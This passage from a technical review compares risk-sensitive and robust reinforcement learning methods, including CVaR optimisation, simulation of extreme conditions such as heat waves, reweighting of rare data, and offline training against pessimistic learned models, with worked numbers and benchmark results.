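Suppose the sampler has raised the guard probability from 20% to 60% and left the fees alone. A run with a guard then has a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and a run without one has a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2. Runs with a guard make up 60% of the sample but only 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of the total weight, which matches the original guard probability. The estimate now uses three times as many runs with a guard. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least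 1/α, enough to make up for the runs that the standard method discards. Real samplers only approximate the tail, so the reduction is smaller.

The 80 runs under original conditions are a safeguard, because the harshest conditions can change as the policy improves, and a sampler that had narrowed its range too far would not cover the new ones. For example, once the policy has learned the long route, the guard no longer affects its returns, and the sampler gradually shifts back to the original conditions.

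Neither half of CeSoR works alone in the maze. With only the sampler, α is 0.05 from the start and the tail still fills with runs that return −32. With only the gradual schedule, the update includes runs on the long route, but it favours the short route at first because a large α puts more weight on average return. By a rough calculation from the results above, ignoring differences in starting position, the long route has the better tail average once α falls below about 0.75. The schedule reaches that value after about 50 of the 250 updates, but by then the policy's runs no longer include the long route.

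It's less clear why adding the sampler fixes this. Greenberg and colleagues explain that harsher conditions keep the policy risk-averse while α is still high. But with exact importance weights, the expected update would be the same as with the schedule alone. The sampler may help by making the estimates less noisy. It may also help because the algorithm clips its weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which makes the harshest runs count for more than they should. The published ablations remove the sampler or the schedule but not the clipping, so we can't use them to distinguish these explanations.

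### Driving and allocating servers

In the second experiment, a simulated car has to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader picks a new action every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of runs contain an emergency stop. The target was α = 0.01, so the standard method trains on only the worst 4 runs in each batch of 400.

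CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of runs was 28% lower than the baselines'. The standard CVaR method did worse in the tail than ordinary training, which doesn't consider the tail. The CeSoR policy stayed farther behind the leader, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary policy had.

Clipping can also matter a lot in this task. Suppose the sampler raises the probability of hard braking tenfold, to 0.02, and scales the other actions down in proportion. The correct weight for a run with one emergency stop is then about 0.14, and clipping raises it to 0.2. With two stops, the correct weight is about 0.014, so clipping makes the run count about 14 times as much as it should. The policy therefore trains for a somewhat more dangerous leader than the real one. That may be harmless or even useful, but the result is no longer quite the CVaR at the stated α.

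In the third experiment, the policy decides every minute whether to add or remove a server that handles user requests. A new server takes two minutes to start. On average, one simulated hour in 72 contains a surge that doubles the rate of requests. The cost is the sum of waiting time and server time, and α is again 0.01.

The policy trained with the standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR's policy usually ran five and added more during a surge, while the policy from ordinary training usually ran four. CeSoR's tail cost was 44% lower than with ordinary training and 17% lower than with the standard CVaR method. Its average cost was 7% higher than with ordinary training but 33% lower than with the standard CVaR method. Eight servers alone cost 57,600 per hour in the simulation's units, compared with 36,000 for five.

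The results are good, but the policies were very small, with at most 32 neurons in a single middle layer, and the published intervals reflect variation between test runs, not between repeated training runs. The sampler also depends on a sensible choice of adjustable conditions. In the server task it could change only the frequency of surges, so it couldn't specify exactly one surge per run. When set to refit to the worst 30% of runs, it failed to find harsher conditions at all.

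A bigger limitation is that CeSoR needs control over the training conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that this is unrealistic in many domains. The objection is weak for hand-built simulators, because an engineer can set the parameters directly. It is stronger for models learned from data, where the engineer can change only the conditions that the model takes as inputs. CeSoR also works only with policy-gradient methods.

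### EPOpt's warm start

EPOpt uses a simpler schedule that switches once, partway through training, from α = 1 to the target value. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that penalising poor runs from the start may restrict the exploration needed to find good ones. This explanation is close to blindness to success, though they describe unstable learning rather than a halt in learning.

The warm start worked on the hopper, probably because the policy with the best average and the policy with the best tail are similar there. Both have to hop forward without falling, and the second only needs more margin. In the maze, the two policies take different routes, and Greenberg and colleagues report that a warm start from ordinary training only encouraged the short one.

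*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to lowering α gradually, because the policy may get stuck at the solution with the best average. In one of its test problems, a betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, winning each with probability 0.8. Betting everything every time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. A warm start that fully converged on this strategy would create its own tail barrier, because once α fell below 0.74, every game in the tail would have the same result and the gradient would be zero.

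### Keeping every run

Mead and colleagues propose keeping all the runs but capping their returns at a value C, so that training maximises the average of min(G, C). They prove that this has the same solution as maximising CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns. The threshold formula for CVaR helps explain why. It contains the expression z − (1/α) × E[max(z − G, 0)]. With z fixed at C, only the average shortfall below C depends on the policy, and minimising that shortfall is the same as maximising the average capped return.

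With a cap of 0 in the Guarded Maze, a run that goes nowhere still scores −32, while one on the long route scores about 0, so the gradient can distinguish them. Good runs on the short route also count as 0, while its heavy fees count in full. By a rough calculation, this lowers the short route's average to about −5, below that of the long route.

Nobody knows the right cap before finding the best policy, so the algorithm gradually moves C towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns. If C fell to −32, all capped returns would be equal and learning would stop again, so Mead and colleagues also set a minimum for C slightly above the return of a policy that does nothing.

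Luo and colleagues instead mix an ordinary policy, which can learn from all stored runs, with an adjustable one trained with the CVaR gradient. A learned weight determines how often to use each policy in each state. This suits problems where caution matters only in a few states. In their version of the maze, the safe route differs from the ordinary policy's choices only at the starting point, after which the ordinary policy can take over. Mead and colleagues point out that the two policies will not overlap this much in general.

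### Quantile gradients

The most recent of these methods, from January 2026, adds a second source of gradients. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR at α is the average of all quantiles between 0 and α. They maximise

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average quantile between 0 and α)

Both terms have the same value, so splitting the objective doesn't change which policy is best. It changes how the algorithm estimates the gradient. The first term uses the standard CVaR gradient, with its worst runs only. The second can use every run, because quantiles, unlike CVaR, have a valid step-by-step decomposition for finding the best policy. It works like this:

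1. A network predicts ten quantiles of the future return from each state. For each run, the algorithm draws a quantile level between 0 and α, and the prediction at that level becomes the run's target.
2. After every step, the algorithm subtracts the reward from the target and, with an adjustment for discounting, looks up which quantile of the next state matches the remainder. After a lucky start, less remains to be earned, so the level drops.
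3. In the simplest version, each action's score is the current level minus the predicted probability of missing the target. At a level of 0.1, an action that misses it 4% of the time scores +0.06, and one that misses it 30% of the time scores −0.20.
4. The algorithm adds the two gradients, with ω = 0.5, and refits the network on all the runs.

An action can now have a positive score, and a successful run contributes to learning even if its return is far above the tail. Luo and Delage tested the method on three hand-built simulations, with ten training runs for each. In each simulation, a risky region adds random noise to the reward without changing its average.

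| Task | Risky region | α | Standard CVaR gradient | Return capping | Quantile gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | One cell on the short route | 0.1 | No reasonable policy | High returns, but not always the safe route | Quickly settled on the safe route |
| Lunar lander | Right half of the ground | 0.2 | Slower to reach high returns | High returns, but some risky landings | Nearly always landed on the left, best tail average |
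| Balancing a pole | Positions to the right of 0.01 | 0.2 | Slow learning, but mostly avoided the region | High returns, but did not consistently avoid the region | High returns and mostly avoided the region |

The mixture policy improved only marginally on the standard gradient in the lander task. It learned faster in the pole task, but more slowly than the other alternatives. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out because it requires control over the environment's randomness, so there is no direct comparison with the quantile method.

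The set-up put the standard gradient at a disadvantage. Each update used 20 runs, so at α = 0.1 the tail contained two, and one of those set the quantile and so contributed nothing to the gradient. Larger batches would probably have helped in the lander and pole tasks, though not in the maze, where the lowest returns were tied. Return capping had some advantage in the maze because Luo and Delage gave it the correct cap.

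There is no proof that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. In the lander and pole tasks, Luo and Delage reduced ω to zero partway through training, so the final phase used the standard CVaR gradient alone. This resembles CeSoR's schedule, which uses successful runs to guide the early updates and the worst runs to determine the later ones.

Quantile gradients don't require control over the training conditions, but they can't make up for rare events missing from the batch. In the server task, a batch of 20 simulated hours would contain no surge about 76% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing about surges from such a batch even if training used every run.

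## How are extreme conditions simulated when data on them are scarce?

Worst-case weighting can't create a heat wave that the simulator never produces, so extreme conditions have to come from another source. CeSoR's sampler makes rare conditions more frequent, but someone must first specify which conditions it may change. Other methods create hard cases by steering a learned model towards low returns, calculating difficult starting states from physics, or searching for weather in which the controller's estimates are uncertain. All of these methods did better than simpler training in simulated tests, though the evidence is weaker for the most extreme conditions. Giving rare records more weight when fitting the model can also help, but a flexible network may lose the benefit if it is trained for long.

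### Steering a learned model towards bad outcomes

AD-RRL, the algorithm of Foffano and colleagues, uses a model learned from data, unlike EPOpt and RAPO. It is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network best known for generating images. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to recorded trajectories, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new trajectory, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. All ten time steps of the trajectory take shape together, which reduces the build-up of errors from step to step. One iteration goes like this:

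1. Run the current policy in the target environment and store the results.
2. Refit the diffusion model, along with a second network that predicts the return of a trajectory, even a partly denoised one.
3. Pick a stored state as the start of a new trajectory and fill the rest with noise.
4. At each denoising step, work out how the predicted return depends on the states in the trajectory, and shift them slightly in the direction that lowers it. The actions still follow the current policy.
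5. Train the policy on the finished trajectories with A2C.

The shift in step 4 changes the average of the distribution from which the model draws the next, less noisy trajectory:

new average = usual average − c × Σ × g

Here g is the gradient of the predicted return, Σ is the variance of the noise at that step, and c sets the strength. With N denoising steps, AD-RRL uses c = √(2 log(1/α) / (N × gᵀΣg)). For α = 0.1 and 50 steps, this moves the average by about 0.3 standard deviations per step. Because the formula divides by the size of the gradient, the shift is just as large when the predicted return barely varies, a drawback that RAPO's fixed KL budget shares.

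The formula is meant to keep any trajectory from becoming more than 1/α times as likely, which is the limit in the dual form of CVaR. Foffano and colleagues allow each denoising step a factor of (1/α)^(1/N), so that the factors for all N steps multiply to 1/α. But in their proof they check the factor only at the centre of the shifted distribution. The factor keeps growing further out on the bad side, so some trajectories can exceed the limit. The KL divergence stays within log(1/α), because each step adds at most log(1/α)/N. That is the limit used in entropic value at risk, so AD-RRL can be more pessimistic than CVaR at the same α.

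The tail fraction also applies to ten-step trajectories, but a hopper episode can last 1,000 steps. The allowance can therefore compound over a long episode, as it does with per-step budgets.

Foffano and colleagues tested AD-RRL on five simulated control tasks. The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, the algorithm on which they built theirs, because it uses the same kind of diffusion model without steering it towards low returns. These are the average returns under the training physics, with standard errors:

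| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3280 ± 14 | 3347 ± 52 |
| Half-cheetah | 4126 ± 247 | 3879 ± 626 |
| Walker | 4358 ± 187 | 3489 ± 457 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |

Only the difference on the reacher is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Still, there is no sign that steering costs much in ordinary conditions.

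When the masses, friction, gravity or motor strength were then changed without retraining, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods, including PPO with domain randomisation, in most tests. PolyGRAD's small lead on the hopper disappeared once the physics changed. Since AD-RRL and PolyGRAD differ mainly in the steering, this is good evidence, obtained with a learned model, that the steering itself helps. However, the target environment was still a simulator.

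AD-RRL's returns fell under some of the largest changes, including a much heavier cart in the pendulum task, where most methods came close to failing. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their model generates trajectories that are hard but still plausible under the training physics, so it rarely produces the motion of a very different cart. A looser limit would allow stranger trajectories, but the model would have less data to support them.

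AD-RRL uses one learned model rather than an ensemble, so it cannot use disagreement between models to check whether a bad trajectory is a real danger or a prediction error. Training is also slow, taking 3 days and 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 2 days and 14 hours for PolyGRAD and half an hour for PPO on a laptop.

### Calculating hard starting states from physics

An engineer who knows roughly how a system behaves can calculate some of its hard cases directly. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from an approximate linear model:

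next state = A × state + B × action + unknown error

Standard software computes a linear controller and a safety envelope from the known matrices A and B. The envelope is the set of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1, an ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits. If the linear model were exact, the controller would keep any system that starts in the envelope inside it. States on the boundary, where sᵀPs = 1, count as the worst cases because a small disturbance there can push the system out.

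Boundary states can be computed without a search because an ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated sphere. For example, a simplified cart-pole might have two variables, position and angle, with limits of 0.9 and 0.8 radians. If the envelope is an upright ellipse that touches both limits, its boundary points are (0.9 sin t, 0.8 cos t). At t = 45°, the position is 0.64 and the angle is 0.57 radians. Both are well within their limits, but the combination lies on the boundary.

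The full cart-pole also has two velocities. Cao and colleagues placed 85 starting states on its boundary and trained a policy from each one twice. The policy adds a learned correction to the linear controller's action. One of the 170 training episodes broke the safety limits, compared with 154 of 170 when they drew starting states uniformly.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the uniform draws came from a box around the envelope. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid fills at most π²/32, or 31%, of its box, so at least 69% of the random starts lay outside the envelope. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower failure rate to their method avoiding many states from which no controller could recover, which means many of the "worst cases" were easier than the random starts.

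The finished policies provide better evidence. When random friction was added, the policy trained on boundary states kept the system inside the envelope from starting states throughout the envelope, while the policy trained on random states did so from a much smaller region. A fairer baseline would have drawn its random states from inside the envelope.

On a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, boundary training also produced more safe starting states than uniform sampling, and rewards varied less between training runs. Random starts drawn from a box miss the envelope more often here because there are six dimensions, so at most 8% of them can lie inside it.

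Cao and colleagues also trained a quadrotor policy from boundary states without the linear controller. After 400 episodes, the policy had no safe starting states. A policy gains little from hard cases in which it never succeeds, which is similar to the blindness to success in the maze.

The experiment with a four-legged robot didn't test uniform sampling. A policy trained on only one hard condition, walking forward at 1 m/s on snow, followed speed commands better than a conventional controller and a purely learned policy, including on a wet road. The purely learned policy had ten times as many training steps, but it also lacked the linear controller, so the result is weak evidence about how to choose starting states.

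For a building, the equivalent would be to start simulated afternoons with the rooms already at the edge of the comfort range, which would create difficult states but not difficult weather.

### Searching for weather at the edge of a controller's ability

ActivePLR, the algorithm that Jang and colleagues developed for their one-storey building, does create weather. It adjusts the averages of the same five weather variables that their domain-randomisation baseline draws at random. PPO trains the policy, and ActivePLR chooses the weather for each simulated year:

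1. Start from ordinary weather and measure how uncertain the critic is about the future return. The algorithm runs the critic ten times, switching off a random tenth of its neurons each time, and takes the variance of the ten answers.
2. Change the weather in the direction that raises (uncertainty − γ × distance from ordinary weather), where γ here is a penalty rate, not the discount factor. Repeat this 91 times within fixed limits.
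3. Train the policy for a year in the resulting weather, and record how wrong the critic's predictions were.
4. In some years, replay an earlier weather pattern instead. Patterns with large errors, or with out-of-date records, come up more often.

The distance penalty biases the search towards ordinary weather. Suppose one pattern has an uncertainty of 4 at a distance of 2, and a more unusual one has an uncertainty of 6 at a distance of 9. With γ = 0.5, they score 3 and 1.5, so the algorithm ranks the first higher.

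ActivePLR is related to worst-case weighting, but it favors conditions with high uncertainty rather than low returns. This concentrates training where the controller may still have something to learn. If a policy handles heat waves badly but the critic predicts this with confidence, step 2 of ActivePLR does not favor generating more of them.

Jang and colleagues compared the trained policies in ordinary Arizona weather and in five kinds of hand-designed extreme weather. None of the policies had trained on those particular extremes. Averaged over all six conditions, ActivePLR improved the reward by 3% relative to ordinary training. It clearly outperformed the other methods in the hot drought, the cold and windy weather and the cold snap, but not in the humid heat wave or the erratic weather.

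The method was designed for extreme weather but helped most in ordinary weather, where it improved on ordinary training by 9%. The overall gain was 3%, so the average gain in the extreme conditions was below 3%.

These figures understate the improvement in comfort. Across the six kinds of weather, predicted dissatisfaction exceeded the 20% limit on 15% fewer days than with ordinary training, the best of the other methods for comfort. Jang and colleagues give no separate figure for energy, so it isn't clear whether the extra comfort required more electricity.

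Domain randomisation did surprisingly badly in the extreme weather, performing only about as well as a fixed thermostat rule and worse than training on ordinary weather alone. The wide sampling ranges may explain this. Jang and colleagues allowed outdoor temperatures from −31 to 61 °C and humidity from 3 to 100%, so uniform draws can combine 50 °C with 90% humidity, far outside anything people experience outdoors. A method that replayed the more instructive of these random patterns did better than plain randomisation but still worse than training on ordinary weather.

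Jang and colleagues expected a larger γ to help in ordinary weather and hurt in extreme weather. They tried four values with ActiveRL, a version of the algorithm that omits the replay in step 4, and larger values helped in both. The best was 0.5, the largest they tried, so an even stronger preference for ordinary weather might do better. This is evidence against the idea that harsher training always makes a controller more robust.

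The policies were also tested on 120 weather files from across the United States. ActiveRL had a higher reward than ordinary training on every file, with a median improvement of 5%. The files represent typical meteorological years, so the test shows that the policy works in many climates but doesn't show whether it copes with heat waves.

Training on more heat waves may also be of limited use if the controller cannot predict them. Jang and colleagues' policies receive the current weather but no forecast, so they cannot easily cool a building in advance. Boitel and Zhang's controller receives short-term forecasts and has a memory of recent measurements, so it could in principle learn to prepare for a heat wave.

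All the ActivePLR results come from a hand-built simulator. With a model fitted to only a few weeks of data, the same search could easily select weather conditions for which the model's predictions are wrong.

### Giving rare records more weight when fitting the model

If the data contain a few extreme events, the model can learn more from them. Ordinary fitting minimises the average squared error, to which rare events contribute little. In the year with 120 heat-wave hours out of 8,760, if the model's typical error of 0.2 °C doubled during the heat wave, the average squared error would rise by only about 4%, even though those hours matter most for a robust policy.

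*Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, a 2018 paper, describes this problem for robots that seldom reach a reward. Its solution is to keep two stores of trajectories, one with high rewards and one without, and fit the model to equal amounts of each. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses a milder correction for rare wins and losses in a game. It weights each class of outcome by the inverse square root of its frequency. Applied to the heat wave, the options compare like this:

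| Weight on each heat-wave hour | Heat wave's share of the total weight | Effective number of records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary fitting) | 1.4% | 8,760 |
| 8.5 (inverse square root) | 10.5% | 5,400 |
| 72 (inverse frequency) | 50% | 470 |

The last column uses the same measure as the effective number of models in an ensemble. With a weight of 72, half the fit depends on 120 hours from one event, including their noise and anything specific to that week. The square root seems a sensible compromise, though none of these experiments tested it on weather.

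Other methods use the model's errors to decide what to emphasise. *PROWL* (2026) trains an adversarial policy to find trajectories that a video-predicting model gets wrong, then orders the model's training by difficulty. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) perturbs recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error. This method needs no new data, but the perturbations should be small, because nobody recorded what happens after the altered state.

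Large errors can also come from noise that no model could predict. A broken temperature sensor, for example, would produce many records with large errors, and giving them more weight would make the model worse.

### Do these weights survive long training?

A network flexible enough to fit every record can reduce all its errors to zero without trading one against another, and the weighted total is then zero whatever the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but it had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point, so even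 extreme weights changed the predictions no more than a different starting point did.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the sample weights' effect. But the size of that effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and it's unclear how to choose a penalty that gives the weights the right amount of influence.

Later work mostly supports the finding and narrows down when it applies. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave it a theoretical basis. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the finding to the usual loss function for classification rather than the size of the network. With that loss, the penalty on an example shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident about it. With a loss that shrinks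 more slowly, the weights keep their effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models too small to fit every example, where the choice of weights still matters.

A dynamics model predicts numbers, not classes, so the most relevant analysis uses squared error. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) solves a simplified network exactly. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn the distinctions among the rare ones. Weighting by the inverse square root of frequency makes the network learn everything at the same speed but doesn't change the final fit.

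The same pattern appeared in a real network trained to recognise handwritten digits from 100 examples of each common digit and 10 of each rare one. Without sample weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. Weighting the samples led to balanced progress on all the digits by step 70.

By the same rule, a model would take about 8.5 times as long to learn a heat wave with R = 72 as to learn ordinary weather. This is a rough estimate because the theory covers separate classes, not continuous temperatures. It still suggests that weights are most useful when training stops early, as it often does for dynamics models to avoid fitting the noise. Engineers can check this by setting aside some heat-wave hours and measuring the error on them throughout training, with and without weights. The weights are helping only if they lower that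 error at the point when the engineers plan to stop.

A model that fits rare events accurately may still fail to predict them. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) introduces a test in which a model is shown a demonstration of a physical rule and then predicts what happens from a new starting state. When one rule is much more common in training, predictions may follow it even if the demonstration clearly supports a rare one. A building model could similarly predict normal cooling when recent measurements show that the compressor is struggling in the heat.

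The more direct remedy is to collect more of the rare data, where this is possible and safe. In *World Action Verifier* (2026), a model started with 200 recorded transitions and received 100 more in each of three rounds. Random collection missed many of the rare interactions that mattered. Choosing actions where the model disagreed with a separate video-based prediction gave lower errors from the same amount of data. A building's operators can't create a heat wave, but they can run safe tests on the hottest days.

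## How is a policy trained against the worst of several learned models?

Models fitted to data disagree most where data are scarce. Training against the worst of their predictions therefore steers a policy away from actions whose results nobody has recorded. RAMBO retrains the models themselves to predict worse outcomes, 1R2R picks bad next states out of their predictions, and robust regularised policy iteration uses whichever model gives the lowest value. All three do well on recorded robot data, but the standard tests leave the robot's physics unchanged, so they measure protection against model errors and give little evidence about harsher conditions. RH-UCRL, which keeps collecting data as it trains, and a 2026 planning method that makes a finished controller more cautious both held up better when the physics changed.

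### One backup with five predictions

RAMBO, 1R2R and robust regularised policy iteration work offline, which means that the data are fixed and the policy can't try anything out before it goes into use. An engineer might have two years of logs from a building and no permission to experiment. All three methods train a critic, and the critic learns from targets. Computing one target is called a backup:

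target = reward + γ × (value of the next state)

Five learned models produce five predicted next states, and the algorithm has to combine their values. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, two actions both earn a reward of 2. Action A is rare in the data, and the models predict next states worth 50, 48, 46, 40 and 16. Action B is common, and its predicted next states are worth 34, 33, 33, 33 and 32.

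| How the values are combined | Target for A | Target for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 38.0 | 31.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 37.0 | 31.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 30.4 | 31.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Minimum | 16.4 | 30.8 |

At α = 0.9, each prediction can have at most 1/(5 × 0.9) = 0.22 of the weight, so the four worst get 0.22 each and the best gets the remaining 0.11. This barely changes A's target. At α = 0.5, the ranking of A and B flips, and taking the minimum gives A a very low target. B's target hardly depends on the rule because the models agree about B.

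A one-point reduction per backup accumulates because the next backup starts from the lowered value. If every step had the same spread of predictions as A, the reductions would add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, they would add up to 100.

### RAMBO makes the models pessimistic

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) keeps the ordinary backup but changes the models it uses. It starts from a robust MDP whose ambiguity set contains every model that stays close to the best-fit model on the recorded transitions. Away from the data, these models can differ without limit. The true dynamics lie in this set with high probability, and when they do, any policy's worst-case value is no higher than its true value. Earlier theoretical work showed that the policy with the best worst-case value is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the data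 cover.

Nobody has a practical way to find the exact worst model in such a set, so RAMBO approximates it by alternating training, as RARL does, with the model itself as the adversary:

1. Fit seven networks to the data and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
2. Start from recorded states and simulate rollouts of two or five steps, each with one network picked at random.
3. Train the policy and the critic on a mixture of half recorded and half simulated transitions.
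4. Adjust the networks to reduce λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 iterations, with 1,000 small updates to the policy and 1,000 to the networks in each.

To lower the policy's value in step 4, the algorithm simulates a transition and computes reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (expected value of the action). The expected value of action A is 38. If the network produces the next state worth 16, the result is 2 + 0.9 × 16 − 38 = −21.6, and the update makes that state more probable. If it produces the one worth 50, the result is 2 + 0.9 × 50 − 38 = 9, and the update makes that state less probable.

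The second term of the loss counteracts the adversarial term wherever there are recorded transitions. Rigter and colleagues set λ, the weight on the adversarial term, to 0.0003, so the model's predictions stay close to the data where they exist and drift towards bad outcomes elsewhere. Training could become unstable and the critic's values extremely negative when λ was too high, and the adversarial term had no effect when it was too low.

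RAMBO doesn't rely on disagreement between the networks. All five become pessimistic, and in principle a single network would be enough. This is an advantage if the ensemble's disagreement is a poor measure of its error, a concern that partly motivated the method.

The pessimism also builds up gradually, because the networks are first fitted in the ordinary way. In a toy problem with a single action, Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO, a method that lowers the critic's values directly. COMBO's updates created false peaks in the critic's estimates, where the policy could get stuck. Over 20 seeds, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. The difference is small, but it is consistent with CVaR training, where caution from the start can keep a policy from finding good solutions.

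### 1R2R picks out bad next states

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, fit the models once and leave them alone. Their algorithm, 1R2R, changes which predictions end up in the training data:

1. Start from a recorded state and let the policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten candidate next states. Each draw picks one of five networks at random and samples from the distribution it predicts.
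3. Value the candidates with the critic.
4. Give them the weights that CVaR assigns at the chosen α, and draw one candidate with those weights.
5. Store this transition and carry on from the new state, for one or five steps in all.
6. Train the policy and the critic on half recorded and half simulated transitions.

With ten candidates, α = 0.9 means discarding the best one and picking at random from the other nine. Rigter and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.9 was the best setting on nine of the twelve deterministic datasets. Such mild values can work because the budgets compound from step to step. A single budget for the whole run would need long simulations, in which the models' errors accumulate.

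Resampling penalises both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose the value of the next state falls by K points per degree of indoor temperature, the models' means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_E, and each model predicts normal noise with standard deviation σ_A. Then

CVaR = average value − c × K × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where c depends only on α and is 0.80 at α = 0.5. In the earlier temperature example, σ_A was 0.2 °C, and σ_E was under 0.1 °C on the 31 °C afternoon and about 1 °C on the 45 °C one. With K = 1, the penalty is about 0.17 points on the ordinary afternoon and 0.80 on the extreme one.

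The formula does not distinguish noise from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. A well-understood room where people keep opening windows could get the same penalty as a heat wave absent from the training data, although more data would help only in the second case. Rigter and colleagues suggest, as future work, setting the level of caution separately for each.

### Robust regularised policy iteration uses the lowest target

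Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, take the minimum. Their algorithm, RRPI, backs up the value

target = reward + γ × min over models of E[soft value of the next state]

soft value of s = τ × log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

Q(s, a) is the critic's value for action a in state s. The second average is over the actions of a reference policy, which is a recent copy of the current one. The soft value is close to the value of the best action when the temperature τ is small, and close to the reference policy's average when τ is large. (Lin and colleagues write α for τ, but this α is unrelated to the tail fraction.) After each critic update, the algorithm moves the policy towards the reference policy multiplied by exp(Q/τ), which makes better actions more likely while limiting how much the policy changes in each update.

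Lin and colleagues prove that repeated backups converge, and that no round of training lowers the policy's worst-case return. The second proof is short:

1. The regularised objective is the return minus τ times the policy's divergence from the reference policy.
2. For the old policy the divergence is zero, so its worst-case objective equals its worst-case return.
3. The new policy maximises the worst-case objective, so it scores at least as high.
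4. The divergence is never negative, so the new policy's worst-case return is at least as high as its worst-case objective.

This holds if each round finds the exact maximum, which isn't guaranteed with a neural network. The worst case also covers only the fitted networks, which can all make the same mistake.

The minimum is also taken afresh for every state and action, so RRPI assumes sa-rectangularity, which can make it overly cautious.

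Comparing the policy with a familiar one can limit such caution. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARMOR, which also trains a model adversarially, but to reduce the policy's performance relative to a reference policy. For a building, the reference could be the existing thermostat schedule. Copying the schedule gives a difference of zero in every model, so the best policy's worst-case difference can't be negative. If one of the candidate models is accurate, the new policy should do at least as well as the schedule, even where data are missing.

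### Scores on deterministic robot tasks

D4RL, the usual benchmark for offline methods, contains data from simulated robots. On its scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. "Random" data come from a random policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data are everything collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" data mix its runs with an expert's. The simulators are hand-built, but the algorithms see only the recordings and have to learn their own models. These are averages over the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, with CQL as a well-known method that uses no model:

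| Data | CQL | RAMBO | RRPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 9.6 | 24.4 | 31.4 |
| Medium | 66.5 | 85.8 | 94.0 |
| Medium-replay | 77.4 | 83.5 | 92.5 |
| Medium-expert | 102.3 | 81.8 | 111.0 |

The first two columns come from Rigter and colleagues and the last from Lin and colleagues, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. RAMBO clearly performs poorly on medium-expert data. 1R2R averaged 72.9 on the medium data, between the scores of CQL and RAMBO.

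RRPI averaged 89.1 over 18 datasets, the highest of the eight methods in its comparison. PMDB, an older method that aims for a percentile of performance across models, came second with 88.2. RRPI's lead comes from one dataset, the walker's medium-replay data, where it scored 96.4 and PMDB scored 79.9. Without that dataset, PMDB would be slightly ahead, so this isn't much evidence that training against the worst model works better than a gentler rule like PMDB's.

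The ablations are more informative about whether pessimism itself helps. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, scores fell on all 18 datasets and varied more between runs on every one. The median drop was about 10%, and the largest was 72%, on the hopper's random data. The networks and regularisation stayed the same, so this is good evidence that selecting the worst model matters when models are learned.

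RAMBO's adversarial term raised its average score over the twelve robot datasets from 57.9 to 68.9. But Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset, including λ = 0, which removes the adversarial term, and reported the best. λ = 0 was best on four of the twelve datasets, so the whole gain comes from the other eight. Counting six more datasets in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, λ = 0 was best on 8 of 18. RAMBO scored 67 points in total on those mazes, while IQL, a model-free method, scored 378. One suggested reason is that policies trained in learned models are too aggressive and run into walls.

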